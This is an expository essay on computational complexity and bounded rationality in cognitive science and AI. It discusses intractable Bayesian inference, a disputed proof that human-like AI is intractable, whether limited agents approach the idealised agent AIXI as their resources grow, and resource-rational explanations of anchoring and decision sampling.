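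Dagum and Luby (1997) point out in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* that the hardness result applies to networks that may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. In the party network, for example, a condition has no chance of holding once the guests have broken it. If every probability stays above some fixed value, such as 0.01, Dagum and Luby's method can estimate the probabilities efficiently. However, Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi showed in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities* that this restriction does not help with the related problem of finding the most probable explanation.

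*Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) uses that related problem as its main example. The task is to find which combination of hypotheses is most likely to be true, given a network and some observations. If a patient may have any combination of 20 diseases, a doctor has about a million combinations to compare. Finding the most probable combination is NP-hard, and so is finding one that is nearly as probable, or one whose probability reaches a fixed threshold, however low. In *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout (2015) distinguishes four senses of "approximating" the best explanation and argues that the problem is intractable in general in all four.

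Modellers may find this hard to believe, because their approximate programs often run fast and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that the programs do so only for some of the inputs the model allows. They agree that minds probably use quick, inexact methods, but they argue that a modeller who says so still has to specify the inputs on which those methods work.

Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, consider another reply, that people only behave as if they performed the calculation. This does not help if it means that people give the calculated answer for every input, because they would then be computing the same function by another method, and the proofs cover every method a computer could run. If people give that answer only in familiar situations, the modeller must again say which situations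 those are. Saying that evolution equipped people with good shortcuts, as in resource-rational analysis, is not enough either. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that this only moves the intractable problem to evolution.

### Confining the explosion

Parameterised complexity lets modellers specify which inputs are easy. It describes an input by its size, n, and by another quantity, k, that captures some aspect of its structure. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it in at most f(k) × n^c steps, where c is a constant. The function f may grow exponentially or faster, but it must not depend on n.

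Suppose that every clash on the pizza menu involves at least one of k strong-tasting toppings, such as olives or anchovies. The customer can try all 2^k combinations of strong toppings. For each one, she goes through the rest of the menu and adds every topping that she would still like with the strong ones. The mild toppings never clash with each other, so she can judge each one separately. She then keeps the best pizza she has found. This takes about 2^k × n steps, and the table shows how long that is at 100 steps a second.

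| Toppings on the menu (n) | 5 strong toppings | 50 strong toppings | Trying every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 seconds | 36 million years | 4 × 10^20 years |
| 1,000 | 5 minutes 20 seconds | 360 million years | 3 × 10^291 years |

Making the menu ten times longer multiplies the time by ten, while adding ten strong toppings multiplies it by about a thousand. On a long menu, the method is fast enough to use if k, the number of strong toppings, is 5 but far too slow if k is 50, although complexity theorists call the problem fixed-parameter tractable in both cases.

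In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, Van Rooij (2008) argued for replacing the demand for polynomial time with this weaker condition, because the stricter demand might exclude true theories. The tree-width of a Bayesian network measures roughly how far the network is from a simple branching structure. It is 1 for a chain of causes in which each event depends only on the one before, and higher when many variables depend on one another in loops. Kwisthout and colleagues note that finding the most probable explanation is tractable if the tree-width stays below a fixed bound. The modeller then keeps the exact function but claims that it applies only to inputs within that bound.

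This repair replaces a mathematical problem with the empirical claim that k is small in the situations people deal with. Sometimes the claim yields a prediction that psychologists can test. For example, an analysis of one Bayesian model of how people infer each other's goals implied that the task should generally be hard when someone pursues many goals at once, but easier if one combination of goals is far more probable than the others. The evidence so far is mixed. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews several cases in which people cope with problems outside P that are fixed-parameter tractable, but also a case of social reasoning in which the problems people find harder are not the ones that are harder according to complexity theory.

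### Knowing how to answer

Complexity theory may also help to explain what it is to know something. When Aaronson wrote his essay, the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1, which has nearly 13 million digits. A computer could eventually find the next prime by testing one number after another, yet nobody would say that "the first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1" names a known prime. Aaronson suggests that the difference is speed. There is a fast method for writing out the digits of 2^k − 1 for any k, but nobody knows a comparably fast method that is sure to find the next prime.

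He thinks much ordinary knowledge is the ability to answer a family of questions in a reasonable time. Knowing Spanish or calculus means having a method for answering such questions. Similarly, a four-year-old may not understand the sentence "addition is commutative", but if someone asks her whether rearranging a stack of books would make it taller, she will probably get it right.

Treating knowledge as a set of methods need not imply omniscience, even if a person who knows two methods also knows every method she could build from them. In 1965 Alan Cobham found axioms that limit what she can build. They start from simple operations such as addition and multiplication. Anyone who can compute f(x) and g(x) efficiently can also compute f(g(x)) efficiently, and can repeat an efficient step many times as long as the step never makes its input longer. These axioms generate exactly the functions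 computable in polynomial time. They exclude raising one long number to the power of another, because the result may have exponentially many digits.

Aaronson does not claim to have solved the problem of omniscience. An agent who satisfies these axioms can already compute every polynomial-time function, so it is unclear what she could gain by learning a new algorithm. He replies that she may have an ability without knowing it, and accepts that this requires a further account of how people know their own methods. His approach also works best when questions can grow without limit. It doesn't explain why a reader in 1700 was unsure of the four-square theorem, because a single theorem has no growth rate.

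### A proof about learning to behave like a person

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim a complexity-theoretic proof that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under highly idealised conditions and tries to obtain such a system by learning from data. If the task is intractable even for her, they argue, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

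Ingenia can draw samples from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. She has to find a program, no longer than a given length, that produces human-like behaviour more often than chance. This is a low standard. If five of 100 possible responses are human-like, a random choice succeeds 5 per cent of the time. The margin above chance may shrink as the size of the situation, n, grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. With a margin of 1/n and n at 1,000, a success rate of 5.1 per cent would be enough.

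The proof starts from Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be intractable. Someone provides samples of inputs labelled 0 or 1 and promises that either a short program predicts every label or no short program does appreciably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which is true. If Ingenia had a learning method that worked for every distribution, she could run it on these samples and test the resulting program on new ones. A program that clearly beat chance would show that the labels were predictable. So if Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, no such learning method can exist.

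Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objected that D changes its meaning. At first it is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can sample in polynomial time, including one whose labels come from a scrambling function designed to be impossible to reverse. The proof shows that no method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew in outline. Human behaviour is just one distribution and has a great deal of structure, such as chess moves following the rules of chess.

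He adds that the same proof would work if "image recognition" replaced human-like cognition throughout. The proof would then imply that no program can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, although programs have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. Language models suggest something similar about human behaviour. If the situation is a piece of text and the behaviour is the next word, they already produce a human-like word far more often than chance. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about learning every distribution and so implies little about any particular one.

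Guerzhoy uses the party puzzle to show that a problem can belong to a hard class and still be easy. When conditions may mention three guests, no known method solves every puzzle quickly. But Ann, Bob and Cem's host used conditions that mention only two, and puzzles of that kind can be solved quickly however many guests there are. Also, learning algorithms are built to favour certain patterns, and this may suit the data they are used on. The networks that first did well on ImageNet, for example, had a structure particularly suited to photographs.

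One way to rescue the proof would be to show that human behaviour is varied enough to include the hard distributions, since people can follow arbitrary instructions. Guerzhoy replies that human working memory is small, so people usually carry out long procedures on paper. If the data include their written steps, learning may become much easier. If the data omit those steps, learning may become impossible for an uninteresting reason, as when predicting an encrypted message without the key. He does not claim that learning human behaviour is tractable, and he thinks a proof that its distribution is "almost" arbitrary would be highly interesting.

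Van Rooij and Guest still maintain that AI systems cannot scale to human capacities and are only "decoys". Their conclusion may be true, but the theorem does not support it without evidence about how people behave.

Guerzhoy's objection also affects Ingenia's role as an idealisation. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues made her task easier in some respects so that its difficulty would be a lower limit on the difficulty of the real one. But they also made it harder by requiring her method to work for every distribution, so the inference fails unless human behaviour is among the hard cases.

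The objection does not apply to the results about Bayesian networks. There the modeller claims that people find the best explanation in every network, so a critic may choose the hardest network she can find. In the argument about learning, the critics added the requirement that a method work for every distribution, which no engineer had claimed to meet.

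## Whether limited agents approach the unlimited one as resources grow

A physicist can ignore air resistance because a falling stone behaves more and more like a stone in a vacuum as the air gets thinner. If agents behave more and more like the unlimited agent AIXI as they get more time and memory, results about AIXI are a first approximation to results about real machines. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, drew this comparison with physics and claimed that we can regard existing approaches to AI as effective approximations to his theory.

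Wang writes in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that limited and unlimited systems have fundamentally different properties, and that limited systems do not necessarily converge on unlimited ones. Taken literally, the claim about convergence is hard to dispute, since a pocket calculator with a million times more memory would still only do arithmetic. The interesting disagreement is about which limited agents do approach the unlimited one, in which respects, and how soon.

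### The long ellipsoid and the infinite cylinder

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes limit properties from limit systems, which people confuse when they take a quantity to infinity. A limit property is the value that some property approaches along a series of systems. A limit system is an actual infinite system at the end of the series, with its own properties.

His examples are geometrical. Cutting a sphere of radius 1 in half and inserting a longer and longer cylinder between the halves makes a capsule. Stretching the whole sphere evenly in one direction makes an ellipsoid, roughly the shape of a rugby ball. In both cases the limit system is an infinitely long cylinder of radius 1. The table gives the ratio of surface area to volume.

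| Total length | Capsule | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the sphere) | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 2.069 | 2.367 |
| 200 | 2.007 | 2.356 |
| Limit property | 2 | 3π/4, or about 2.356 |
| Infinite cylinder | 2 | 2 |

An engineer could safely use the infinite cylinder to estimate the ratio for a long capsule. For a long ellipsoid, the same estimate would be about 15 per cent too low. Making the ellipsoid longer would not remove the error, because the ellipsoid as a whole always tapers, even though any fixed stretch around its middle becomes more like a cylinder.

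Sometimes there is no limit system. As a sphere's radius r grows, its ratio of surface area to volume, 3/r, approaches 0. But no infinite sphere has this ratio, because every point in space is a finite distance from the centre. Fletcher (2018), in *Minimal Approximations and Norton's Dome*, argues that an approximation can have the advantages of a simple model even when no consistent infinite system corresponds to it.

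For minds, the series consists of agents with more and more time or memory, and the limit system is the unlimited agent. The property might be how much reward the agents earn, or whether they cooperate. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma resembles the ellipsoid because, by Neyman's theorem, players whose memory grows slowly enough can cooperate however long the game gets, while unlimited players defect in every round. The task of writing down the largest number possible resembles the growing sphere, because there is a best answer for every time limit but no best answer when time is unlimited.

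### Beliefs that become coherent in the end

The clearest evidence for convergence concerns logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described a program that assigns a probability to every sentence in a mathematical language and revises these probabilities daily as a slow theorem-prover supplies proofs. The paper treats each probability as a price. If the program gives a conjecture a probability of 60 per cent, traders may buy or sell a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if the conjecture is true. The program is a logical inductor if no trader who calculates in polynomial time and risks only a limited loss can make unlimited profits from it.

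This condition forces the prices towards omniscience. Every price must settle down, because if the price of a ticket swung between 40 and 60 cents for ever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60, making 20 cents each time. The price of a proved theorem must settle at $1. If it settled at 90 cents, a trader could go on buying tickets at a sure profit of 10 cents each. Garrabrant and colleagues use arguments like these to show that the prices obey all the laws of probability in the limit.

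They also show how to build such a program. It lists all the permitted traders, limits what each can lose, and gives less weight to those further down the list. On day n it combines the trades that the first n traders would make and looks for prices at which the combination can earn almost nothing. A computer can carry out every step, so the omniscient believer is the limit of a series of believers that a computer could run, as Bohr's atom is the limit of a series of atoms with slower and slower electrons.

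Convergence alone guarantees very little. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) points out that a reasoner could give a theorem any probability until the proof arrived, then switch to 1, and still be coherent in the limit. Logical inductors do better because traders also exploit patterns. If a logical inductor charged 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 when some distant digit of π is a 7, a trader could sell tickets for one digit after another and keep the money nine times in ten. The price therefore approaches 10 cents for distant digits that the inductor has not calculated, provided that no fast method predicts them.

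But no program can calculate in general how long the approach takes. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can take any theorem and any price below $1 and calculate a day after which the theorem's price will stay above that level. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1, so anyone with such a program could identify unprovable sentences by finding a level that the sentence's price had still not exceeded after the calculated day. That would give a general method for deciding what is provable, and no such method exists.

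The program would still be a logical inductor if its prices were nonsense for the first million days, because the definition rules out only unlimited profits. The theory therefore doesn't determine what the reader in 1700 should have thought about the four-square theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their program uses its resources inefficiently and does not select which questions to work on, and they call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

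### A small relative of AIXI

Convergence of behaviour is harder to establish. Veness, Ng and colleagues announced the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), and *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) reports tests of it on nine small tasks. The agent replaces AIXI's two impossible calculations with feasible ones. It averages over prediction trees instead of considering every program, and these trees use only the most recent part of its history, between 32 and 96 bits in these tests. It also samples possible futures instead of examining all of them, looking between 2 and 12 cycles ahead.

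The agent began each task without knowing the rules. In one task, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. The agent loses 1 point each time it listens, and listening locates the tiger correctly 85 per cent of the time. It gains 10 points for opening the door with the gold and loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger. The table shows what the agent needed to perform nearly as well as possible on five of the tasks.

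| Task | Cycles of experience | Futures sampled per decision | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four squares | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s |
| Simplified poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

The rock-paper-scissors opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. The best policy is to play scissors until rock beats it, then play paper. This earns 0.25 points a round on average, and the agent earned the same. A version that sampled futures without building a search tree earned 0.20.

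The hardest task was a version of the arcade game Pacman, with about 10^60 possible states, in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a pill that makes them vulnerable. Its score improved as it gained experience and as it sampled more futures.

These results show that AIXI can inspire a working design, and Hutter thought they had silenced the criticism that his theory was only a theory. They don't show that the design approaches AIXI. Suppose an environment gives a reward on cycles 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. A very short program describes it, so AIXI would soon learn the pattern. But a prediction tree uses only a fixed stretch of recent history. However long that stretch is, the gaps between rewards eventually exceed it, and the tree then has no record of when the last reward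 came. With unlimited search, this agent would plan perfectly, but it would still be using a poor model of the world. Its designers acknowledge it would be unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound.

They also had to make it try random actions, because planning its exploration as AIXI does would have taken too much computation. Their theorem that its average reward can approach the best possible covers only environments in which no mistake is permanent and a fixed stretch of history is enough for prediction. (They admit that the step from the theorem to the actual program is not completely rigorous.)

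### When looking further ahead makes play worse

Hutter suggests that practical methods could come from a general principle, much as chess programs use shortened versions of minimax search. Minimax is Shannon's procedure of working backwards through the game tree. The shortened version stops a few moves ahead and estimates who is winning there. Dana Nau recalls in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* that until about 1980 almost everyone believed searching deeper would generally improve the decision. Donald Beal and Nau then found games where searching deeper makes the decision worse, an effect known as game-tree pathology.

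A simple game shows how this can happen. Each player always has two moves. Winning positions are scattered at random, and at every level 62 per cent of positions are wins for the player about to move. The program's estimate of who is winning is wrong 10 per cent of the time at every level. The table shows how often the program misjudges its current position.

| Moves searched ahead | Chance of misjudging the position |
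|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 11.7% |
| 2 | 14.1% |
| 3 | 16.0% |
| 4 | 19.3% |

A position is lost for the player about to move if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. To identify it as lost by looking one move ahead, the program has to evaluate both of those positions correctly, which it does only 81 per cent of the time. Its error rate on lost positions therefore rises from 10 to 19 per cent. Its error rate on won positions falls to about 7 per cent, which is not enough to compensate.

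A program that could search to the end of the game would play perfectly, as the unlimited player does. But over the first four moves of search, each extra move takes the program further from perfect play.

Most real games escape this problem. In chess, a good position usually leads to other good positions, so errors are less independent. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, later work by Nau and others found the effect strongest in games with many possible moves, little similarity between neighbouring positions and a coarse scale for estimates. It also appeared in parts of chess. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran a program that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, and deeper search made its play worse. When the program could recognise wins at various levels, the effect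 disappeared. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006), however, calls the effect a practical problem in finding routes across a map.

Nguyen and Ramanujan found the same effect in UCT, the sampling search that the AIXI approximation adapts, even though UCT provably finds the best move as search grows without limit. They tested it on artificial games, 500 for each combination of settings, with between 10 and 100,000 rounds of search. When every move but one threw away a won position, UCT chose worse moves with more search under all the settings in their main experiments. The effect almost vanished when only half of the alternatives lost.

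They also proved that UCT can get worse with more search if it explores too evenly, even when its estimate of every position is perfect. UCT values a move by averaging the positions it has examined after that move, including many that sensible players would never reach. Deep in the tree, the share of winning positions is nearly the same after a good move as after a bad one, so the averages no longer distinguish the two moves. The proof that UCT succeeds in the limit is correct, but it doesn't cover a program that stops earlier.

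### Longer reasoning in language models

Language models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and on most tasks longer reasoning gives better results. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks where longer reasoning gives worse results. In one, the prompt states that someone has an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. As the models' reasoning grew longer, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 85 and 90 per cent, and DeepSeek R1's fell from 70 to 30 per cent on prompts with five distracting statements.

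The evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy is stronger for Claude than for DeepSeek. Claude's accuracy fell both when Gema and colleagues asked for longer reasoning and when they compared its shorter and longer answers to the same question. DeepSeek's fell only in the comparison between answers, which can't show that length caused the errors, because reasoning that has already gone wrong may also run longer. The researchers found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests.

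Training can also change the result. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), the performance of an untrained model that answers questions about sound collapsed as its reasoning grew longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning and penalised needless length, accuracy reached 77.1 per cent, and the best reasoning length was only 35 to 40 tokens (short pieces of text). These studies show that whether extra computation helps depends on the procedure that uses it. They give no reason to think that longer reasoning generally harms language models.

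### Simple rules and small samples

Using more information can also make predictions worse. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues found that rules relying on a single clue sometimes predict new cases better than statistical methods that weigh all the clues. Statisticians explain such results by splitting the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

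Bias is the error that remains after averaging predictions over many samples. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict.

Suppose a café opens four days a week. It averages 105 customers on two of those days and 95 on the other two. The standard deviation is 20 on each day. A simple rule predicts the overall average for every day, and a richer rule calculates a separate average for each day. The noise is the same for both rules, so the table leaves it out.

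| Weeks of records | Simple rule: bias² + variance | Richer rule: bias² + variance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 + 25 = 50 | 0 + 100 = 100 |
| 12 | 25 + 8.3 = 33.3 | 0 + 33.3 = 33.3 |
| 40 | 25 + 2.5 = 27.5 | 0 + 10 = 10 |

The simple rule is always off by 5 customers, but the richer rule does worse for the first twelve weeks because it fits too much random variation.

This example is weaker evidence against the unlimited agent than it may seem, because the café owner lacks data, not computing time. An unlimited Bayesian agent could average the two rules instead of picking one, and rely more on the richer rule as records accumulated. AIXI's preference for short programs has a similar effect. The example does count against the idea that an agent always gets closer to the ideal by copying one of its features. The owner who adopts the ideal agent's attention to detail without its weighting of hypotheses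 makes worse predictions than before.

### The theory of second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster described this pattern in general terms. They showed that when the best outcome requires several conditions and one of them can't be met, meeting more of the others may make things worse.

Pollution is a common illustration. Buyers value the first tonne of a paint at $9,000, the next at $8,000 and so on, down to $3,000 for the seventh. Making each tonne costs $2,000 and produces smoke that does $5,000 of damage. In an ideal market, firms would compete and pay for this damage. If nobody can make firms pay for it, a monopolist will sell four tonnes at $6,000 each. Those are worth $30,000 to buyers and cost society $28,000, a gain of $2,000. Competing firms would sell all seven tonnes, worth $42,000, at a cost to society of $49,000. Introducing competition meets one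 more condition of the ideal but turns a gain of $2,000 into a loss of $7,000.

Joshua DiPaolo's *Second Best Epistemology* (2019) applies the theory of the second best to belief. It separates norms that describe a perfect thinker from norms that help an imperfect thinker compensate for her faults. Christensen's example of a mathematician who gets one proof in a hundred wrong shows the difference. An ideal reasoner never makes a mistake in a proof and is certain of whatever she has proved. The mathematician cannot avoid mistakes. If she were still certain of every theorem she proved, she would risk $1,000 to win $1 on each one, and over a hundred proofs she could expect to win $99 and lose $1,000.

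Julia Staffel's *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) is more hopeful, arguing that people who can't have fully coherent probabilities may still benefit from getting closer to coherence, provided they do so in the right way. Suppose someone gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6. Her squared errors add up to 0.52 whether or not it rains. If she lowers both numbers to 0.55, the total falls to 0.505, and at 0.5 it is 0.5, again in either case. But if she became coherent by changing the numbers to 0.1 for rain and 0.9 for no rain, and it then rained, her total would be 1.62. In this example, moving towards the nearest coherent probabilities is sure to reduce the error, while becoming coherent in another way can increase it.

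### When an approximation is safe

The ancient method for finding the square root of 2 repeatedly averages a guess with 2 divided by that guess. It is an example of a safe approximation because the guesses approach a definite number and each is closer than the one before. The user can also tell how close she is, because the root always lies between the guess and 2 divided by the guess. At 1.5 the error is less than 0.17, and at 1.4167 it is less than 0.005.

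An unlimited agent is a safe guide to a limited one under similar conditions. The unlimited agent must exist. As resources grow, the property being studied must approach its value for that agent, like the capsule's ratio and unlike the ellipsoid's. There must also be a bound on the difference that remains at the limited agent's actual resources, and logical induction cannot provide such a bound in general. If an engineer wants to add resources a little at a time, each addition must help, or the program must be able to identify and keep its best answer so far. If some of the ideal's conditions will never be met, the engineer needs a separate reason to think that meeting the others is an improvement.

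Few results about AIXI come with all of this, so whoever applies one to a real machine has to check whether that particular conclusion still holds. Measurement can help with part of this check. Nguyen and Ramanujan advise anyone who uses UCT to plot its performance against the amount of search before relying on it. Such a plot is informative over the range it covers but can mislead beyond it. In the game with two moves, a complete search would play perfectly, but someone who measured the program only at depths of 0 to 4 would expect a complete search to play terribly.

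## Which features of minds disappear when limits are removed

An unlimited agent could be a good guide to how much reward a limited agent can hope for and still lack most of the features of minds that psychologists study. People attend to a few things at a time, forget, use rules of thumb, divide tasks into parts and stop thinking before they are sure. If people do these things only because their resources are limited, an unlimited agent would do none of them, so a theory of that agent cannot explain them.

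### Searching in the head and searching in the world

Simon's chess player searches in his head, so with unlimited computation he would never have to stop searching early. Simon's house seller would still have to stop early, because he has to wait for each new offer.

Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and waiting for each new one costs $200. If the seller has an offer of $18,000, the next offer will beat it one time in five, by $1,000 on average, so waiting is worth exactly the $200 it costs. The best policy is therefore to take the first offer of at least $18,000. A seller with unlimited computation would still use an acceptable price, as Simon's does, at least when the seller knows what offers to expect.

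Attention also has two jobs. One is choosing where to look. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, only the fovea, a small part of the retina, gives fine detail, so an agent with human eyes would have to make this choice however fast it could think. The other job is rationing thought. The psychologist Nilli Lavie proposed that a hard task uses up most of a person's mental resources, while an easy one leaves some over. A student in an important exam doesn't notice the coughing around her, but someone reading casually in a café overhears the next table. An agent with unlimited mental resources could take the exam and still notice all the coughing.

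Forgetting keeps Wang's system NARS within its fixed memory, and in people it may also make remembering easier. Someone looking for her keys finds them more easily if today's place comes to mind more readily than earlier ones. But forgetting can also make useful information harder to recall. When Macrae and MacLeod gave people 20 facts about an imaginary island, those who practised ten of them remembered the other ten less well than people who had practised none. An agent with unlimited memory could store every location with its date and look up the latest, so it would gain nothing by suppressing the rest.

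Rules of thumb are a mixed case because they reduce the need for data as well as thought. Simsek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, found that people or machines can make substantial progress in learning simple decision rules from only a few examples. An unlimited agent might have just as few examples, but it could weigh the simple rule against all the richer ones, as in the café with too few weeks of records, and would not have to adopt it as a shortcut.

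AIXI still has to learn from experience and act before it is certain, but it is less clear whether it reasons. The encyclopedia raises the question of whether ideal thinkers make inferences at all, given that all their information is immediately available to them. The equation for AIXI determines an action but doesn't describe any intermediate steps by which the agent works it out.

### Three limits on human minds

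*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces many features of human intelligence to three limits: people have little time to learn, one brain each to compute with, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another.

People have limited time, so they must learn from limited data. Anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived, and even a lifetime provides less than a million hours of experience. By contrast, OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on over 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths compares to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech. To learn from far less data, people need good inductive biases (whatever influences a learner's conclusions apart from the data), many of which evolution may have supplied.

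Griffiths attributes subgoals to limited computation. Mathematicians have shown that 20 moves are enough to solve a Rubik's cube from any position, but the shortest solutions fill a huge look-up table and have little structure that a person could learn. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves. Their methods fit into a short booklet and include subgoals such as completing one side first. An agent with enough computation could plan all the way to the end and would not need subgoals. It would still have to pick up a key before opening a locked door, but it would not have to treat getting the key as a separate problem.

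Because people cannot copy their memories to one another, they need teaching, language and institutions such as scientific journals. Machines that can directly transfer what they have learned may not need these.

An agent with unlimited computation is free of only one of Griffiths's limits. Two such agents in different places would still have information to share, and each would still have to learn from limited experience. The human ability to learn from a few examples is therefore not evidence against modelling intelligence with unlimited computation. Subgoals are better evidence against it, because they are a large part of how people solve problems and an agent with unlimited computation does not need them.

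Griffiths thinks a system without these limits may still be intelligent, but with a different "flavor" of intelligence. He therefore agrees with much of what Wang says about the causes of human intelligence but not with Wang's definition of intelligence. *Less is More* (2025) also treats limited capacity as a design principle for the brain. It draws on Horace Barlow's proposal that the brain uses efficient codes to get as much information as possible through unreliable neurons. It offers an interpretation of the brain rather than an experimental test, and the most directly relevant experiments are older.

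### Stopping an estimate early

In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped on. The people then estimated how many there were, and their answers were too close to the number on the wheel. Tversky and Kahneman called that number an anchor, and thought people adjust their estimates away from it but not far enough.

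Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, explained anchoring as the result of stopping early. In their model, the mind moves from guess to guess, and the first guess influences the later ones until many have been made. Suppose the first guess is off by 20 minutes and each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining error. If the agent loses 10 points for each minute of error and each adjustment uses up time worth 15 points, the fifth adjustment is worth making because it saves about 16 points. The sixth would save only 13, so the agent should stop after the fifth, with an error of 6.6 minutes. An unlimited agent would continue until no error remained, because it would lose no points by adjusting.

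Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this model by varying the penalties for time and errors. Online participants studied ten examples of a bus's earlier departures, then saw when a passenger had reached the bus stop and predicted when he would leave. They could earn up to 100 points per prediction. Each participant did the task under four conditions, which combined a penalty of either 0 or 30 points per second of thinking with a penalty of either 0 or 10 points per unit of error.

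In the first experiment, participants started from their own initial guess, which the researchers inferred from the pattern of errors. In the second, participants first had to say whether the passenger would leave before or after a stated time, and that time served as the anchor. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task or left incomplete data, the researchers analysed 24 participants in the first experiment and 43 in the second. The table shows how far the average participant moved from the anchor towards the correct answer.

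| Anchor | Cost of time | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own first guess | None | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Own first guess | 30 points a second | 19.6% | 42.5% |
| Time stated in the question | None | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| Time stated in the question | 30 points a second | 24.5% | 32.0% |

People adjusted less when the penalty for time was high and more when the penalty for errors was high. The comparison within the last column is the most informative, because people adjusted less when time was penalised, whereas an unlimited agent would use no time and so give the same answers whatever the penalty. Predictions also shifted with the stated time, averaging 12.06 minutes with a late anchor and 10.03 with an early one.

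The percentages do not measure how far people fell short of the ideal. The buses' departure times were partly random, so even a perfect forecaster's predictions would have varied less than the actual times did. Each cost also had only two levels, so, as Lieder and colleagues acknowledge, people might switch between a fast and a slow way of estimating instead of adjusting their effort gradually.

### Deciding on one imagined outcome

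A driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel could imagine possible traffic conditions and take whichever route is faster in most of them. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) worked out how many of these cases, or samples, she should imagine if each takes time. They assumed that she imagines each outcome in proportion to its probability given her evidence.

If the better route is faster with probability p, a driver who thinks the choice through completely picks the faster route with probability p, and a driver who imagines only one case does so with probability p² + (1 − p)². When p is 0.7, these probabilities are 70 and 58 per cent. The table extends the calculation to a long series of decisions in which p is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1. A right choice earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and imagining a case takes one second.

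| Cases imagined per decision | Correct choices | Net points an hour if acting takes 5 s | Net points an hour if acting takes 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 200 | 57 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 180 | 63 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 154 | 62 |
| 101 | 74.8% | 17 | 15 |
| Unlimited, taking no time | 75.0% | 360 | 90 |

Most of the benefit of imagining cases before a decision comes from the first one. If acting takes five seconds, a person who imagines only one case per decision earns more than anyone who thinks longer, because she makes more decisions. An agent without limits never has to choose between thinking longer and making more decisions, because imagining more cases takes it no time.

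People often answer as if they had imagined only one or a few cases. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked people to predict the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for, say, 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the best possible prediction, but individual answers were about as spread out as real baking times, as though each person had thought of one or two cakes. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei took this as a sign that people use a simple heuristic that differs in kind from Bayesian inference. Vul and colleagues reply that a Bayesian who had to spend time on each sampled case would behave in much the same way.

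In a re-analysis of 25 published studies where people repeatedly guessed which of two options would pay, people seemed to use more samples when more money was at stake (correlation 0.61, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because the studies differed in other ways too and the researchers inferred the number of samples from the choices themselves.

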